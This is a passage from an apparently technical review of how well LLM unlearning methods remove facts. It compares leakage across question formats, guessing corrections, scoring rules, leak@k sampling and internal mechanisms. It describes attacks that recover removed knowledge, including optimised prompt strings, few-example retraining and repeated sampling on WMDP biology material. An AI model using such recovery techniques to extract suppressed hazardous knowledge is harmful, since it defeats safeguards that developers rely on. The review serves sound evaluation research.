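| DPO with refusals | 48.9 (33.0) | 27.3 (20.4) | 4.4 (1.2) | 11.6 (6.1) |

None of the methods came close to removing the facts in any question format. The largest fall, 58 per cent, cut the probability of the correct answer from 46.1 to 19.3 per cent. A developer who tested only direct questions would conclude that refusal tuning worked best, although it had almost no effect on multiple-choice answers.

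Ye and colleagues sort these failures into two patterns. In the first, which they call cross-task transfer failure, unlearning weakens as the test format becomes less like the training format. This is clearest in refusal tuning and DPO, which train on questions. Their effect is strongest on direct questions, weaker on cloze sentences and weakest on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO, which train on prose, lower the probability by similar amounts on direct questions and cloze sentences.

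Refusal tuning lowered the probability of correct answers by 58.1 per cent on questions about the chosen person and by 48.1 per cent on the retain set, the questions that the model should still answer. Ye and colleagues also saw the model refuse questions unrelated to the person. On general benchmarks, refusal tuning and DPO had little effect on scores for MMLU and TruthfulQA, which use multiple choice, but clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model answers in its own words. These results are consistent with the model having learned to refuse direct questions, largely regardless of subject, with much less effect on cloze and multiple-choice items.

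*DUET* (2026) reports a small result that is consistent with this for another method. The study tested models by rewriting questions about the Harry Potter books as passages to continue. The version of the method that did best overall was trained on questions that had also been rewritten as statements, so the training and test prompts had a similar form.

The second pattern, unseen-token generalisation failure, concerns the answer rather than the question. If unlearning acts mainly on the tokens in the forget text, the model may still be able to give the fact using other tokens, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or the separate digits of 1947.

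The spelled-out questions test this most directly, because they ask for exactly the same facts as the direct questions and start from a similar probability. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer a probability of 46.1 per cent as ordinary text and 42.5 per cent when spelled out. After gradient ascent, these fell to 26.5 and 36.3 per cent, so the model had become more likely to spell out the answer than to give it normally. The same reversal occurred with all four methods. Some forgetting did affect the spelled-out answers, since gradient ascent lowered their probability by 14.6 per cent on the forget set and only 4.2 per cent on the retain set, but the effect was much smaller than on ordinary text.

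Multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Some of the probability on the correct letter may be guesswork, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that conclusions can depend on whether one scores the letter or the text of the option. Training on a single form may also not fully explain the results. Ye and colleagues' own method edits the model's weights without any forget text, yet it too had a far larger effect on direct questions (a fall of 71.5 per cent) than on multiple choice (24.5 per cent).

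### A different pattern on Mistral

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B. Gradient ascent and NPO again had similar effects on direct questions and cloze sentences, with falls of 41 to 55 per cent. In multiple choice, they lowered the probability of the correct letter by only 3.0 and 3.5 per cent. Refusal tuning and DPO lowered it by about 11 per cent, reversing the ranking seen on Llama-3-8B. These larger drops do not show targeted forgetting, because the probability also fell by 12.2 and 11.0 per cent on the retain set.

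NPO, gradient ascent and DPO mostly made Mistral worse at spelling out answers of any kind, so the drop in probability for spelled-out answers does not contradict the idea that forgetting fails on new tokens. NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers on the forget set by 79.5 per cent, compared with 53.1 per cent for direct questions, but it also lowered the probability of spelled-out answers on the retain set by 71.6 per cent. The forget and retain drops for spelled-out answers were 54.8 and 41.5 per cent with gradient ascent, and 51.4 and 45.4 per cent with DPO. Refusal tuning left the ability to spell out answers intact, and the model became 3.2 per cent more likely to spell out the facts it was supposed to forget.

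The transfer pattern is also less regular on Mistral. DPO lowered cloze scores by 38.1 per cent and direct-question scores by 36.2 per cent, although it had trained only on questions. Refusal tuning lowered cloze scores less than direct-question scores, as on Llama, but it lowered cloze scores more on the retain set (35.4 per cent) than on the forget set (24.5 per cent). Results depend on the form of the question in both models, but the size of the effect and the order of the methods don't carry over reliably from one model to the other.

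ORT's averages do not show whether the same facts leak in every form or different facts leak in different forms. This matters for keeping a fact secret, because an attacker needs only one form that works. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a stricter rule and counts a fact as forgotten only if none of its test queries reveals it. Each fact has a direct question, a reverse question that gives the answer and asks for the topic, and an indirect question. Each question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions, which makes 45 queries per fact. If every query had an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing the fact, about 60 per cent of facts would fail this test. Leaks are unlikely to be independent, so fewer facts would fail at that rate, but an average of 2 per cent could still hide many recoverable facts.

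### Scientific claims in four formats

In ORT, each method trained on one form. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, put four forms into the forget set and then tested the model on other items about the same claims. They took papers from the corpus used to train OLMo, an open language model, and had GPT-5 extract the main claims. GPT-5 also wrote eight items per claim, two in each of four formats:

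- true/false statements;
- assertion–reason items, where the model judges whether an assertion and a reason are true and whether the reason explains the assertion;
- multiple-choice questions with four options;
- fill-in-the-blank sentences.

After removing claims that OLMo could not answer reliably, the researchers divided the items into two forget sets that cover the same claims but share no items. The computer science part has 170 claims and 536 items in each set. Because both sets contain all four formats, training on one and testing on the other shows whether forgetting extends to new items about the same claims in formats the model has trained on.

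For OLMo, unlearning the first set mostly did not lower accuracy on the second. Gradient difference on the first set lowered exact-match accuracy there from 94.2 to 58.2 per cent, but on the second set only from 89.2 to 88.2. NPO with a retain loss lowered accuracy on the first set to 81.5 per cent and left the second at 89.6. Average prediction loss on the correct answers also rose more on the trained items than on the others after gradient difference, by 2.89 compared with 0.57. On a similar dataset of medical claims, the increases were 7.84 and 0.36.

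The table shows OLMo's error rates (in per cent) on the computer science claims, by format, after training on the first set. Each cell gives the rate for the trained items, then for the other set.

| Format | Gradient difference | NPO with retain loss | SimNPO with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 67.3 / 0.0 | 34.7 / 1.0 | 37.6 / 0.0 |
| Assertion–reason | 50.6 / 17.6 | 18.8 / 8.8 | 45.3 / 8.8 |
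| Fill-in-the-blank | 38.6 / 17.3 | 19.7 / 27.6 | 26.0 / 26.0 |
| Multiple choice | 15.2 / 6.5 | 5.1 / 3.6 | 9.4 / 5.1 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses the particular items and leaves the model's knowledge of the claims intact. The way the items were paired may explain the true/false results, which look like the most striking support for this conclusion. The model got two thirds of the trained items wrong and none of the others, but in the printed example, one true/false item states the claim correctly and the other misstates it. If most of the trained items were correct statements and most of the others were false, a model that had only learned to answer "False" on these topics would do badly on the trained items and well on the others.

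Paul and colleagues do not say how they divided the true and false statements, but their other results fit this explanation. They print three true/false items that the unlearned models got wrong. All three are true statements, and the models from all five methods answered "False". After NPO on the second set instead, the pattern reversed, and the model got 46.5 per cent of that set's true/false items wrong and 1.0 per cent of the first set's. So the zero in the table may reflect a change in the preferred answer, and we cannot tell from it whether the model still knows the claim.

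Assertion–reason errors are also ambiguous, because many came from models that judged both statements correctly but gave the wrong verdict on whether one explained the other. The same happened outside the forget set. After gradient difference, OLMo was tested on background facts from the same papers, which it was supposed to keep. It got 61.8 per cent of the assertion–reason items wrong but none of the multiple-choice items. Paul and colleagues suggest that unlearning damages the model's grasp of relations between facts. Whatever the cause, a high error rate in this format is weak evidence that the model has forgotten a claim.

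Forgetting did spread to the other set in some runs on Llama-3-8B. On medical claims, NPO with a retain loss lowered accuracy on the trained set from 71.9 to 26.7 per cent and on the other set from 56.5 to 15.4. On claims from retracted papers, accuracy on the other set fell from 76.2 to 12.8 per cent. Ignorance alone can't explain scores of 15.4 and 12.8 per cent, because all four formats offer a few fixed answers and random guessing would get at least a quarter of the items right. The model must have been avoiding the correct answers or failing to reply in the required form. Its MMLU score also fell, from 64.8 per cent to 47.3 after unlearning the medical claims and to 51.1 after unlearning the retracted ones.

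Some forgetting also extended to open-ended questions, a format absent from the forget sets. On 50 such questions about computer science claims, gradient difference raised the mean negative log-probability of OLMo's correct answers from 1.39 to 2.59, which corresponds to dividing a probability by about 3.3. There is no matching result for open-ended questions on retained claims, so general damage to the model could explain part of the change.

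How often a paper is cited may also matter. Papers with errors in both sets after unlearning on one tended to have fewer citations than papers with errors only in the trained set. Paul and colleagues suggest that a much-cited claim appears in many other texts in the training corpus, so the model stores it more robustly and training on a few items does not remove all of it. This explanation is tentative because the comparison does not subtract errors the model already made before unlearning.

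### Why the formats rank differently

Unlearning affects multiple-choice answers relatively little in both studies. In the table of scientific claims, multiple choice has the lowest error rate on trained items under all three methods. In ORT, its scores fall the least or second least for every method on Llama-3-8B. The studies agree less on fill-in-the-blank questions. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered scores on these more than on any other format in ORT on Llama-3-8B, but on the scientific claims they usually produced fewer errors than true/false and assertion–reason items.

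Part of the disagreement arises because "fill-in-the-blank" refers to two different formats. The scientific questions include two possible endings in brackets, such as "substantial projection/near-zero projection", and the model only has to copy the right one. They are therefore closer to two-option multiple choice than to ORT's cloze sentences, where the model has to supply the answer from memory.

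The training data also differ. ORT's forget text never trains the model on option letters as answers, which plausibly explains its small effect on multiple choice. That can't explain the results for the scientific forget sets, which include multiple-choice questions with their correct letters. The model still answered most of those same questions correctly after unlearning.

Paul and colleagues propose that multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank items are harder to unlearn because they demand deeper understanding. They do not test this, and their scoring rule offers a simpler explanation. They count an error only when a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. On a true/false item, all the probability lost by "True" can go to "False", so the answer flips once "True" drops below one half. In multiple choice, the lost probability can spread over three wrong letters. If the correct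 letter falls from 0.95 to 0.40 and the others rise to 0.20 each, the model still picks the correct letter. ORT would record a 58 per cent fall, but the error count would not change.

In a small check by Paul and colleagues, multiple-choice answers failed more often. They presented ten four-option questions with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning and 114 afterwards. Accuracy fell across answer positions, so a new preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the drop. Ten questions are too few to compare with the 15.2 per cent error rate on all 138, but they suggest that unlearning can affect multiple-choice answers too. Testing whether multiple choice resists unlearning more than other formats would require the probability of every answer, before and after unlearning, on the same facts in each format.

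## How much of the measured leakage is retained knowledge, and how much is the test?

An unlearned model that has lost a fact can still answer correctly by guessing or using clues in the prompt. Tests can also wrongly record forgetting when a model has only stopped choosing certain answer letters. Correcting for these effects lowers many leakage figures, but some leakage remains even in tests that compare the unlearned model with a retain-only model.

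### Guessing

Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers to a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy a is s + 0.25(1 − s), which rearranges to

s = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 55 per cent therefore corresponds to (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, so the model knows about 40 per cent of the answers. On true/false questions, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the same accuracy would mean it knows only about 10 per cent.

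The formula assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses at random, but the pretrained Llama-2-7B scored 59 per cent on Joshi and colleagues' TOFU items with the help of clues in the questions and options. An accuracy of 55 per cent on those items is therefore no evidence of knowledge. Where a retain-only model exists, its measured score is a better baseline than the theoretical 25 per cent.

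The floor also affects Ye and colleagues' ORT results on Llama-3-8B, where the probability of the correct letter fell by 20 per cent after gradient ascent and 5.7 per cent after refusal tuning. If ORT's items have four options, only the probability above 0.25 can reflect knowledge. Correcting for this multiplies each fall by P / (P − 0.25), where P is the probability before unlearning. If P is 0.70, the falls become 31 and 9 per cent, still smaller than the falls of 42.5 and 58.1 per cent on direct questions.

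The size of the remaining gap depends on P, the score before unlearning. The corrected falls are 28 and 8 per cent if P is 0.90, and 40 and 11 per cent if it is 0.50. A low starting score could therefore explain nearly all of the difference between multiple-choice and direct questions for gradient ascent. It could do so for refusal tuning only if the model had been close to guessing before unlearning.

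### Option letters and answer text

Letter scoring takes the most probable option letter as the model's choice, as in WMDP. Text scoring leaves the options out of the prompt and takes the answer text with the highest average log-probability per token.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* applied both rules to models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material and then received some further training. These models tended to regain the original model's accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, and the difference was clearest for models unlearned with NPO.

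The same study placed an automatically optimised string of tokens before each question. Accuracy was 53.9 per cent when the model chose a letter, but only 26.3 per cent when the researchers checked its open-ended answers. Guessing explains part of this gap. Correcting for it lowers 53.9 per cent to 38.5, while an open-ended answer is rarely right by luck, so the gap in knowledge may be nearer 12 points than 28. But if the researchers scored each open-ended answer by matching it to the closest of the four options, 26.3 per cent would be little better than the 25 per cent expected by chance.

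In a third experiment, the researchers looked for the shortest added string that would make Zephyr-7B give the correct answer. They counted a success if the string was short enough, and they used three definitions of a correct answer:

- When the correct letter only had to beat the other three, RMU and NPO lowered the success rate slightly.
- When it had to beat every token in the vocabulary, both methods lowered the rate a great deal.
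- When the model had to write out the answer's text, RMU lowered the rate, but NPO tended to raise it above that of the original model.

The first two results can differ because unlearning may move probability from the four letters to unrelated tokens. Letter scoring compares only the four letters, so the correct one can still rank first even if the model would almost never output it.

Letter scoring tests whether a model can recognise the answer among the options, and text scoring tests whether it can produce the answer without seeing them. A model that can only recognise the answer still leaks it to anyone who has a list of candidates. Text scoring can also miss knowledge, because the model may assign more probability to a different wording of the right answer, and because some questions make little sense without their options. ORT compares the probability of a letter in one format with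 the probability of the answer's text in another, so part of its format gap may come from the scoring. Scoring the option text on the same items would show how much.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, found that accuracy measured from outputs correlates strongly with accuracy measured from the model's internal scores for the option letters. Unlearned models therefore do not generally select the right answer internally and then refuse to give it or garble it, although RMU is a partial exception. Both measures use letters, so their agreement does not resolve the difference between letter and text answers.

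### Prompt layout

Small differences in the layout of a multiple-choice question can also change the results. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, added a fifth option, "I don't know", to WMDP's biology questions and tested the questions in a standard layout and six variants. The variants changed the line breaks, put the word "only" in capitals, or replaced the letters A to E with lowercase letters or Greek letter names. One used the Greek names in a different order, and one added a reminder to choose "I don't know" when unsure.

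Gu and colleagues measured how often each model chose "I don't know" under different layouts. The standard deviation of this rate across layouts was 1.1 percentage points for the original Zephyr-7B, 12.1 after RMU, and 22.7 after RMU followed by refusal tuning. Some of the spread may be reasonable behaviour, because the reminder gives the model a reason to abstain more often. The figures describe abstentions rather than leaked answers, but an abstention cannot count as a leak, so changing the layout could also change measured leakage.

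This instability can also exist before unlearning. Gu and colleagues repeated the test on a second model, which they call Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another. Its scores had a standard deviation of 23.7 points before unlearning and 11.3 after refusal tuning. Without the measurement from before unlearning, one could easily blame refusal tuning for instability that was already there.

A model's preference for one answer position can also look like ignorance. When "I don't know" was always the last option, the second model chose it on 71.0 per cent of questions after NPO. Gu and colleagues replaced that option with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", and the model chose it on 71.1 per cent. When they shuffled the options in a further test, the rates after NPO fell to 19.2 per cent for "I don't know" and 17.7 per cent for the irrelevant sentence, close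 to the 20 per cent expected from random choice among five options.

NPO also reduced the second model's accuracy on the biology questions to 27.7 per cent, close to chance. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The second explanation is plausible because NPO lowered Zephyr's instruction-following score from 99 per cent to zero.

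Refusal tuning gives a clearer result. It raised the second model's refusal rate on open questions from 5.9 to 15.0 per cent, while multiple-choice accuracy went from 71.1 to 70.7 per cent. Corrected for guessing, both scores correspond to knowing about 61 per cent of the answers. Luck cannot explain scores so far above chance, and unlearning barely changed them, so the knowledge is still there.

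### Tests that supply information

Some tests may teach a model the facts that they appear to recover. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* checked this by training Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Accuracy on held-back questions rose significantly, although the model had never seen the facts needed to answer them. The researchers attribute the rise to regularities that the invented authors share, but practice with the question format may also have helped. A similar rise in an unlearned model would therefore not show that it had recovered forgotten knowledge.

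This objection does not undermine every retraining result. The study also describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues, in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. After training on only five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for the original model. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the retrained model had 95 per cent of the original's margin over guessing. Five examples cannot contain the answers to well over a thousand questions, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

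The results of retraining also depend on format. The researchers unlearned one model with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another with RMU on running text, then retrained copies of each model on each kind of data. The models tended to need fewer examples to regain their accuracy when the retraining data matched the unlearning data in format. A failed attempt to recover knowledge may therefore mean only that the tester retrained the model on the wrong format.

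Optimised prompts are harder to judge because the prompt itself could supply the answers. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and encoding the right letters for 55 per cent of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. Such a string could therefore contain the answers in principle, though this calculation does not show that it does. The optimisation used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to most of the answers. However, it also pushed the unlearned model's internal activations towards those of the original model, which could have passed information about the answers into the prompt.

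To test the idea, the researchers overfitted a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology questions, then used seven of those questions to optimise a string on that copy. Putting the string before the questions raised the untouched Llama model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They take this as a sign that the string carried knowledge into the model, but it may instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

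This objection applies much less to ordinary paraphrases and cloze sentences, because nobody optimises them against the model. They can still contain hints. For example, GPT-5.4 had the correct answers when it wrote Skow and colleagues' paraphrases, so it could have included clues. Testing a retain-only model on the same prompts would reveal such hints, because its score would rise too.

### Untouched models are inconsistent too

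A model can answer one form of a question and fail another even if it has never been through unlearning. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 11,842 questions from six standard benchmarks in four formats (multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open), with three wordings per format. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

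The table gives the results in per cent for four untouched models.

| Model | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.0 | 15.3 |
| GLM4-9B | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| GLM4-32B | 89.9 | 26.0 |

Guessing exaggerates the contrast. A model that knew none of the answers would solve about half of the true/false items and 16 to 25 per cent of the four-option multiple-choice items, depending on whether its guesses vary between wordings. It would therefore solve roughly 60 per cent of the questions in at least one format. GLM4-9B's 76.7 per cent is not very far above this guessing rate.

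Correcting for guessing brings the scores for the different formats closer together. GLM4-9B correctly answered 62.6 per cent of the true/false items, 47.7 per cent of the multiple-choice items, 26.6 per cent of the open questions and 24.8 per cent of the fill-in-the-blank items. After correction, the true/false score falls to about 25 per cent and the multiple-choice score to between 30 and 38 per cent.

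Even so, the inconsistency is real. Fill-in-the-blank questions are hard to get right by luck, yet of the questions GLM4-9B got right in that format, it got only about half (12.1 out of 24.8) right in all three other formats too. So even before unlearning, the model can recall many facts in one format but not in another. Leakage that differs between formats after unlearning may just reflect this existing inconsistency.

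Each query form therefore needs its own scores from the model before unlearning and from the retain-only model. A single floor or starting score for all forms would confuse the effect of unlearning with the difficulty of the format. Larger models tend to be more consistent, as the table shows, so a format gap measured on a small model may not apply to a large one.

### Averages and worst cases

The corrections so far concern average leakage, but the share of facts that leak in at least one form also depends on how much the leaks overlap. Suppose ten query forms each leak 10 per cent of the facts, so the average is 10 per cent. If the leaks were independent, the chance that a given fact leaks in at least one form would be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. It would be 10 per cent if the same facts leaked in every form, and 100 per cent if each form leaked a different tenth of the facts.

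A model's successes on different forms of a question are correlated, because every form draws on the same weights and a fact that the model learned well is easier to reach in any form. Liu and colleagues tested GLM4-9B in four formats before any unlearning. If its successes in the four formats were independent, it would solve 89 per cent of the questions in at least one format and 2 per cent in all four. The actual figures are 77 and 12 per cent, so successes cluster on the same questions. Unlearning could weaken or strengthen this clustering, so worst-case leakage has to be measured fact by fact.

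Guessing distorts worst-case scores even more than averages. If a test asks ten four-option questions about one fact, a model that guesses each time has a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.75^10) of getting at least one right. If a fact counts as leaked when any query succeeds, a model with no knowledge of the facts would therefore appear to leak nearly all of them. Worst-case scores need to be compared with the retain-only model's worst-case score.

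### Repeated sampling

An attacker can also ask the model the same question many times. Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same reply every time. Deployed systems often sample tokens according to their probabilities, so repeated asking can still produce an answer that unlearning has made unlikely.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this with a score of the same name, the expected score of the most revealing reply among k samples. They draw 200 replies per question. If each reply counts simply as leaking or not, and c of the 200 leak, the estimate for one question is

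leak@k = 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k replies that contain no leak. If 2 of the 200 replies leak, leak@1 is 0.01 but leak@64 is 0.54.

They tested Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's 10 per cent split and used a second language model to judge whether each reply implies the correct answer. The table shows the scores when the model samples from its full, unmodified distribution. The last two columns show the results of applying the residual-access formula to these scores. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that uses two-level optimisation. RULE, the study's proposed method, repeatedly samples the model and adds the leaking replies to the forget set. The table shows the version of RULE that is combined with gradient difference.

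| Model or method | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 | Residual access, k = 1 | Residual access, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 1 | 1 |
| Retain-only model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | −1.41 | −2.20 |

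Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, because leakage rises steeply with the number of samples. But most of the rise also occurs in the retain-only model, which never saw the facts. From 1 to 128 samples, NPO's score rises by 0.54 and the retain-only model's by 0.45. With 128 attempts, a model without the knowledge often guesses a plausible genre or profession, and the judging model has more chances to make a mistake. NPO does retain knowledge, since its residual access is 0.31 at one sample and 0.47 at 128, but the effect is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

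Two examples show the difference between retained knowledge and a guess. One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv. When the NPO model could sample from all tokens, the most revealing of its 128 replies gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David. The corresponding reply from the retain-only model named Amos Golan, so the correct name probably reflects retained knowledge. The other question, based on a BBC news article, asks which number will replace 666 on a Polish bus route. Several unlearned models gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 samples, but so did the retain-only model, which had never seen the article and presumably guessed a number close to 666.

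Leaks also cluster on certain questions when the wording stays the same. If every question had NPO's average leak rate of 0.206 per reply, eight samples would give a score of 0.84. The actual score is 0.476, so some questions leak often and others hardly ever.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p limits each draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as k increased, even at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. With top-p at 1, leakage rose with k even at a low temperature. A developer who controls these settings can therefore prevent much of this leakage, but anyone with the model's weights can choose their own settings.

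Leak@k scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model that picks one of four letters at random has a 90 per cent chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. RMU's score on WMDP's biology questions rose with k, but there is no retain-only model to compare it with, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from chance. NPO's score stayed at 26 per cent for every k. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time. They attribute this to excessive forgetting that makes the model avoid the other options, which fits Gu and colleagues' finding that NPO models choose the last option whatever it contains.

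After 128 samples, RULE scores 0.041, while the retain-only model, which never learned the facts, scores 0.622. The RULE model appears to avoid correct answers that an uninformed model would sometimes guess. General damage to the model is unlikely to be the cause, because it scores 0.397 on retained facts, slightly above the original model's 0.369. RULE hides the answers well when the original questions are sampled repeatedly, but it does not make the model behave as if it had never learned them.

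## Why does unlearning one form leave other forms working?

Some leakage remains after these corrections, and the way unlearning methods train the model makes this likely. An unlearning loss acts on particular outputs in particular contexts. Forgetting carries over to another form of the question only to the extent that both forms depend on the same weights, which depends partly on how the model first learned the fact.

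### Outputs that the loss leaves out

Suppose a forget set contains one pair, the question "When was Stephen King born?" and the answer "1947", treated as a single token. Gradient ascent lowers

log p(1947 | When was Stephen King born?)

The multiple-choice version depends on a different quantity:

log p(A | In which year was Stephen King born? A. 1947 B. 1951 C. 1943 D. 1939)

The loss does not include this second quantity, so unlearning could push the probability of "1947" after the direct question close to zero without directly lowering the probability of "A".

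Unlearning the year can still affect the letter indirectly, because the same network produces both outputs. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of "1947" with respect to the model's weights, and h the gradient of the log-probability of "A". A small step of gradient ascent on the loss changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the log-probability of "1947" then changes by −η(g·g) and that of "A" by −η(g·h). With invented values of 0.1 for η, 4 for g·g and 0.4 for g·h, the year becomes about 33 per cent less likely and the letter only about 4 per cent. If g·h is zero, the letter's probability stays the same, and if g·h is negative, it rises. Forgetting can spread from one form to another only through this overlap, g·h, which changes as training goes on.

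A simplified picture of how the model answers shows why the overlap may be small. In this picture, the model first retrieves King's birth year from his name, then converts the year into whatever the prompt requires. For a direct question it writes the year out, and for a multiple-choice item it compares the year with the options and writes a label. If unlearning weakens the retrieval, both forms fail. If it weakens only the step that writes out the year, the direct question fails and the multiple-choice item still works. Both changes can lower the probability of "1947" after the direct question equally, so the forget loss does not favour one over the other.

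The ORT results on Llama-3-8B lie between these extremes, since gradient ascent lowered multiple-choice scores about half as much as it lowered direct-question scores. Ye and colleagues call this pattern unseen-token generalisation failure.

The loss also doesn't specify which tokens should gain the probability that the forgotten answer loses. Suppose the model begins its answer with "1947" with probability 0.90, with "September" (as in "September 21, 1947") with probability 0.06, and with other tokens with probability 0.04. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each token. If the step updates these scores directly, gradient ascent with learning rate η lowers the score of "1947" by 0.10η, raises that of "September" by 0.06η and divides a rise of 0.04η among the rest. Suppressing the bare year therefore raises the full date the most. After writing "September 21," the model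 is in a context that the forget set does not contain, and it may well write "1947" next.

Wang and colleagues name the recall of paraphrased answers as one of two causes of poor generalisation, though their measurements leave this unconfirmed.

RMU's loss acts on internal activations instead of output tokens, but it changes those activations only on the tokens of the forget text, in the contexts where they occur. Skow and colleagues' Hindi experiment suggests that acting on activations makes little difference, since forgetting with RMU depended on the script at least as strongly as with SimNPO.

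### Learning to refuse a kind of question

Refusal tuning has a related weakness. In the King example, the questions the model is trained to refuse are all about Stephen King and all in the same format, the direct question, so several rules would produce the right output on all of them.

| Rule the model could learn | Direct question about King | Direct question about someone else | Cloze about King | Multiple choice about King |
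|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse direct questions | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Refuse direct questions about King | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Refuse anything about King | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |

The developer wants the model to learn the rule in the bottom row, but the forget set covers only the first column, where all three rules give the same outcome. A retain loss on questions about other people would add the second column and penalize the rule of refusing every direct question. It would still not distinguish the two rules that mention King, because they differ only on cloze and multiple-choice prompts, which are in neither the forget set nor the retain set.

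In Ye and colleagues' results on retained facts, refusal tuning roughly halved Llama-3-8B's probability of correct answers to direct questions but hardly changed it on multiple choice. This suggests that the model learned something close to the rule in the top row. They describe the method as training on refusals alone, with no term that rewards correct answers about other people, so the objective does not discourage general refusal. DPO with refusals adds a term that lowers the probability of the correct answer, but this term also applies only after a direct question.

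Unlearning in one format can affect another. Refusal tuning also lowered probabilities on retained cloze sentences, although a cloze contains no question. The model may have responded to features that questions and cloze sentences share, such as a short request for one fact about a person. A multiple-choice prompt looks quite different, with four labelled lines and a one-letter reply.

### The answer in the middle layers

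If unlearning mostly changes the last steps before the output, the answer should still be present earlier in the network. Wang and colleagues looked for it by ranking the first token of the correct answer among all possible next tokens at each layer. In a model unlearned with gradient ascent, the token's rank rose rapidly in the middle layers, though the exact layer varied with the type of knowledge. They conclude that the model still retrieves the fact during processing, and that this is the other reason unlearning generalises poorly.

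However, the correct token also ranked highly in the final layers, and gradient ascent had left much of the knowledge accessible in these experiments. The correct token will rank highly in the middle layers of any model that has forgotten little, so the result does not show that unlearning left the memory intact and blocked it just before the output. Jang and colleagues' finding is also evidence against that as a general explanation, since the scores they read from inside unlearned models mostly agreed with the models' outputs. The layer-by-layer ranking does show that gradient ascent had not removed the retrieval step.

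Wang and colleagues also measured which words of a prompt most influence this step. For each token in Phi-1.3B, they computed how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the token's internal vector, using the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the gradient, which here equals the gradient's squared length. Across three datasets, words that name the subject were on average about 1.9 to 2.6 times as influential as other words, and the effect was strongest in the middle layers.

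This fits earlier interpretability work, which Ye and colleagues summarise. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, collects information about the subject at the last token of its name. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then add the subject's attributes, such as a birth year. A change at this point would affect every form of the question that names King, but an output-based loss does not require the change to happen there.

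### Which words in the prompt support the answer

Unlearning may also weaken the link between particular words of the prompt and the answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested this by deleting the tokens of a prompt one at a time. A token's contribution is

C(token) = LP(full prompt) − LP(prompt without the token)

where LP is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer. If deleting "Scotland" lowers LP from −0.1 to −1.6, the contribution of "Scotland" is 1.5, which means that each answer token becomes about 4.5 times less likely on average. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the key tokens. This is a measure of dependence on the prompt, and it does not use the weights of the model's attention mechanism.

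The study covers six unlearning methods, three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and three bodies of text: BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and WMDP's biosecurity material. For each question, Zhang and colleagues compared the key tokens before and after unlearning, and counted the model's focus as correct if the two sets were similar enough. The table shows how often the focus was correct, averaged over the methods.

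| Material | Correct focus when the model still answers correctly | Correct focus when it no longer does | Gap in points, smallest to largest across methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6% | 35.4% | 9.8 to 57.1 |
| Books | 49.6% | 28.2% | 6.3 to 40.2 |
| WMDP | 24.3% | 18.0% | 0.7 to 9.2 |

One question was about the pay rise that nurses and other health staff in NHS Scotland accepted from April 2023. Before unlearning, the model answered 6.5 per cent, and its key tokens included "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, it no longer focused on these words and answered 7 per cent. When asked how much data a group of hackers stole, the unlearned model still relied on "data" and still gave the right answer, 100 gigabytes.

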